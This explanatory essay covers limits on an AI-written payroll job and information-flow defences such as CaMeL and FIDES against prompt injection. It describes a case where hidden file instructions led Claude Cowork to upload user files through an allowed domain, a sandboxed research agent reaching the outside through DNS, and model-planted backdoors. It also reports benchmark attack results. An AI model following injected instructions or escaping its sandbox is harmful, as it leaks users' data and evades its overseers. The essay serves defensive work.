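Suppose the company's payroll job at first shares a database account with other finance programs, can read and change every payroll record, uses a permanent password, and can contact any address on the internet. The company then adds six limits.

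| Limit | The payroll job with the limit | Harm it removes | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Has its own database account | Use of permissions that only the other finance programs need | Misuse of everything the job's own account can reach |
| Narrow view | Can read only department names and totals | Changes to payroll records, and most leaks of individual pay | Leaks of the totals, and wrong figures in the report |
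| Short-lived credential | Gets a login that expires after ten minutes | Later use of a stolen login | Misuse during the run |
| Egress control | Can contact only the database and the report folder | Direct transfers to outside addresses | Misuse of the permitted destinations |
| Output check | Passes the report to a separate checking program | Extra columns and wildly wrong totals in the report | Plausible errors, and anything sent by another route |
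| Staged release and rollback | Reports to two people for a week before the whole team | Wide or lasting effects of errors that someone notices | Leaks, and errors that appear later |

Giving the job its own account does little by itself, but the other limits depend on it. The company can't narrow the job's permissions while other programs use the same account for different work. With a separate account, the job also appears under its own name in the database's records, and the company can cut off its access without stopping anything else.

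A narrow view is the most useful limit for this job. A view is a stored query that programs can read as if it were a table. In many databases it runs with its owner's permissions, so the job can read the view without any permissions on the salary table behind it. If the view adds up the salaries and returns only totals, the faulty line can log only totals, even if every reviewer missed it. Totals for very small departments could still reveal individual pay. The view could leave those departments out, much as OpenSAFELY leaves out small groups of patients, but a total that jumps the day after someone joins would still give a clue to that person's pay.

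The view is also a program that runs with someone else's permissions, so if the coding agent writes it, the agent still has indirect access, now through the view. This is an improvement, though, because a reviewer can check a query of a few lines much more thoroughly than a whole job. Anthropic makes the related point that, among agents that query databases directly, a company can deploy those with read-only access far more broadly than those that can change live data.

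Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. If the server requests a new login each night, a stolen copy is useless by morning. A credential broker could also keep the login out of the job's memory. But malicious code in the job doesn't need to steal the login, because the server gives it fresh access every night.

The output check follows Lampson's rule that the customer should control legitimate channels. A program that the agent cannot change releases the report only if it has one row per department, each row contains only a name and a total, and the totals are close to last month's. The program checks only the report, so it would miss the salary log. A report that passes could also still leak a little information. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a small leak can do great damage if a capable agent chooses which fact to reveal.

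Staged release gives people time to notice mistakes. The new job could run alongside the old one for a week while two people in finance compare the reports. If the figures differ, the company can roll back to the old version. But a trial in March would not reveal a fault in how the program handles year-end bonuses, and malicious code could stay inactive until the trial ended. Rollback restores only the program. The company would need a backup to repair altered records, and it could not undo the disclosure of a salary to a colleague.

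### When the approved destination is the problem

Egress control limits a program to a short list of addresses. The hard part is knowing what the program can do at each one.

Anthropic learned from an outside report that Claude Cowork's egress filter could let a user's files reach an attacker. Cowork needs Anthropic's API to function, so the filter allowed traffic to that domain. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to send other files from the user's folder to an attacker's account at Anthropic. The filter let them through because it checked only whether the destination was allowed.

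To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy that accepts a request only if it carries the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because, on Anthropic's servers, a Cowork request looks like any other customer's. This case led the company to treat a permitted destination as a capability grant, because allowing Cowork to contact Anthropic had also allowed it to upload files to anyone's Anthropic account.

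If the payroll company keeps its report folder with a cloud storage provider, it could make the same mistake by allowing the provider's domain, which may also allow uploads to a stranger's account. The company needs a rule that allows only its own account and folder, and a tool that can read the requests to enforce it.

Filters can also miss a route. *Tracekit Box* cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about a research agent in a training sandbox that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The network filter did not cover DNS. Tracekit Box removes that route by looking up names outside the sandbox. Its guarantees cover which hosts the program can contact, but not what the program sends to an allowed host or whether that host passes it on.

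These failures are a reason to use established tools where possible. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software in its products held up, while the filter it had built itself failed.

### Labels that follow the data

The six limits control the program from outside. Information-flow control also tracks data as it moves through the program. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes it as governing how data may influence computation and reach other parties after a program gains access to it.

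Each piece of data carries a label, for example a list of the people who may read it. When the program combines two pieces of data, the result gets a label at least as strict as both. If R(x) is the set of permitted readers of x, and the program computes z from x and y, then

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

Before the program releases z to an audience A, a policy checks that everyone in the audience is a permitted reader:

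A ⊆ R(z).

Suppose only the payroll office may read salaries, while everyone may read department names. If a line of code combines a department name with a salary, only the payroll office may read the result. The policy therefore stops the program from writing that result to a log that half the company can open, even if nobody foresaw that a faulty line would try to.

The same policy also blocks the report. Department totals are computed from salaries, so they inherit the salaries' label, which doesn't include the finance team. Someone has to approve a step, called declassification, that relaxes the label so the totals can go to finance. That step needs careful review, because relaxing the label too much would also release individual salaries. Noninterference requires the same kind of exception, because the totals depend on the salaries.

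Labels can also record integrity, meaning whether data came from a trusted source. Anything the program computes from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. A policy can then prevent untrusted data from determining something important, such as who receives a payment. Recent work on AI agents has mostly used labels this way, to stop prompt injection.

### CaMeL: a program for data the model has not seen

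*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, in which one model, like the payroll agent, writes a program without seeing the data the program will process. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explain the design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a reminder.

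1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. The program asks a second, quarantined model to find the address. This model reads the messages but has no tools, and can only return a value.
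4. The interpreter labels the address with its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before the program sends the reminder, a policy examines the tool, the values passed to it and their labels, and allows or refuses the action.

Instructions planted in the messages cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote it without reading the messages. They could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, which the labels and the policy are meant to catch.

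CaMeL's quarantined model reads the data, so a company that wants no language model to see its salaries would have to do without that model. CaMeL also assumes that the privileged model works only from trusted text, but a coding agent usually reads bug reports and project files before it writes anything.

CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the program runs. It turns the program into a simplified map of its possible paths and checks them against rules about the order of events, such as a rule that nobody may disconnect a computer without prior approval. If a path breaks a rule, the model receives that path as a counterexample and tries to repair the program. The map includes some paths that could never occur, so CaMeLoT may reject safe programs. This kind of check would suit the payroll job, which is written hours before its first run.

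### FIDES and the cost of checking

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable if reading it would make the planning model's label stricter. The model can open the variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted data, and the policy may then block important actions.

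For some tasks the planner needs only a small part of the hidden data. To decide whether to create a calendar event, for example, it can have a quarantined model check whether an email contains a meeting request and return only yes or no. This one-bit answer is unlikely to carry a working prompt injection, so a policy might allow the planner to act on it.

FIDES prevents protected data from flowing directly into a forbidden place, but an observer may still be able to infer something about the data from the agent's choice of actions. Full noninterference would prevent this too, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive for practical agents.

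The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. The benchmark also has attack goals, each with malicious instructions planted in data the agent reads. They paired every task with every attack goal from the same setting. The table shows results with GPT-4o. The task completion figures are averages over the four settings, measured without attacks.

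| Agent | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

The attack counts leave out cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. The researchers also marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which makes the zero counts less surprising. A real company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

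Labels alone stopped the attacks even on the basic agent, but they halved the number of tasks it could complete. Hiding data in variables recovered some of that loss. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks enabled grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

### Follow-up tests in 2026

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with eliminating nearly all attacks in AgentDojo at comparable task performance. Later tests support the security claim, but task performance fell more than this suggests. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 task runs on each of two models. With the checks off, it completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded.

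CaMeL does well even without policies because in 97 of the 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks, the attack needed an action that a program written for the user's task would never contain. Writing the program before reading the data is enough to stop those attacks, so only the other 47 pairs really test the labels.

An alternative that relies on programming-language rules has a similar drawback. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that its system completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies on. Garby and colleagues quote much closer results for the two systems, at 8 and 7 tasks out of 21.

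Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents, without data-flow policies. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time when no agent used CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. The remaining attacks all worked because one agent put untrusted data into its instructions to another. A version that sent instructions and data separately stopped every attack.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Many failures happened because the model had to commit to a program without first seeing the data. The drop in task completion may therefore keep shrinking as models get better at planning for several possibilities.

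The benefit is becoming harder to measure on this kind of benchmark, because GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show the model is immune, since adaptive attacks in a large public competition exposed weaknesses in every leading model tested. The benchmark's tasks also involve emails, bookings and payments rather than software development, so they provide only indirect evidence about programs like the payroll job.

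Labels can also reduce the number of actions that a person has to approve, a benefit that task completion rates don't measure. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let agents skip approval when the labels showed that an action complied with policy. With the o3-mini model, a basic agent that needed approval for every important action completed 24% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone. FIDES completed 50%, and a version that told the planner about the policies completed 59%. The researchers assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how well tired reviewers would handle the remaining requests.

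### Whether the author has to be trustworthy

CaMeL and FIDES both treat the planning model as trusted, according to Kolluri and colleagues. That assumption is reasonable for a defence against outsiders, but it does not address the case where the model itself plants a backdoor.

To limit what a program can do, Garby and colleagues use a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They proved that its label tracking is sound, and a computer checked the proof. Even if an attacker completely controls the model that writes a program, the program can do only what a trusted library of tools permits, provided it never uses the command that marks untrusted data as trusted. Someone still has to label the data correctly and put a check in every tool that could do harm.

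For indirect access, this gives stronger assurance than code review can. The company would need to trust a fixed library and its policies, and could then accept any number of programs without judging their authors' intentions. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in how it tracks information through a program's conditional branches.

### Harm within the program's permissions

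A program that must change or disclose something can always do so wrongly. A view that returns only totals is useless for a job that emails payslips. Labels that list each payslip's permitted readers could prevent the job from sending one employee's payslip to another, but not from sending an employee a payslip with the wrong amount.

A job that pays the salaries could do more damage. The company can restrict payments to accounts already on file, allow one payment per employee and cap the total. Within those limits, the code still determines how much each person receives. A 3% error in those amounts might pass every check, and the bank would correctly record each payment as authorised.

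*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) identifies the same limit in CaMeL and FIDES, which check where a value came from but not whether it is correct. A value can be right or wrong whether or not its source is trusted.

Only two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs of Garby and colleagues' own agent, and both exploited this limit. In each case, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Because the user had authorised the agent to follow the file, the system could not use the labels to tell a genuine bill from a forged one. It could have refused all payments based on untrusted files, but then it could not have done what the user asked.

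Mistakes of this kind also happen without an attacker. In some of the maintenance tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues studied, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The program did not check for this and carried on. A payroll job could likewise report last month's totals because this month's were missing, without reading or writing anything it shouldn't.

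### Lost function and upkeep

The limits differ greatly in how much work they take to set up and how much they restrict what the program can usefully do. The payroll report can run with a separate account, a read-only view, an expiring login and a short list of permitted destinations, and still do everything the finance team asked for. These limits rely on ordinary features of databases and servers, and they keep working even if a later version of the job is worse than the first.

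These limits need upkeep. If finance asks for overtime as a separate column, someone with rights over the database must change the view before the agent's new code can work. Each request like this creates pressure to grant broader access once, so that the next change isn't delayed. An allowed destination may also gain new functions after the company has approved it. The company should put someone in charge of the limits and review them whenever the job changes.

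Information-flow control takes more work than a view. Someone must label the data, write a policy for every tool and run the program in a system that tracks the labels. Judging by the tests, some useful tasks will also stop working. These drawbacks are hard to justify for a fixed report when a view can keep nearly all individual salaries out of the program. Information-flow control makes more sense for an assistant that handles many kinds of private data and untrusted text, because nobody can write a narrow view in advance for every request.

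For jobs that need broad permissions, the company should concentrate on preventing harm that is hard to notice or reverse. The finance team will probably notice a wrong total in a report, and the company can correct it the next day. A leaked salary may go unnoticed, and a payment may be difficult to recover. The payment job is therefore worth delaying so that a person can compare its totals with last month's, even if the morning report runs unattended.
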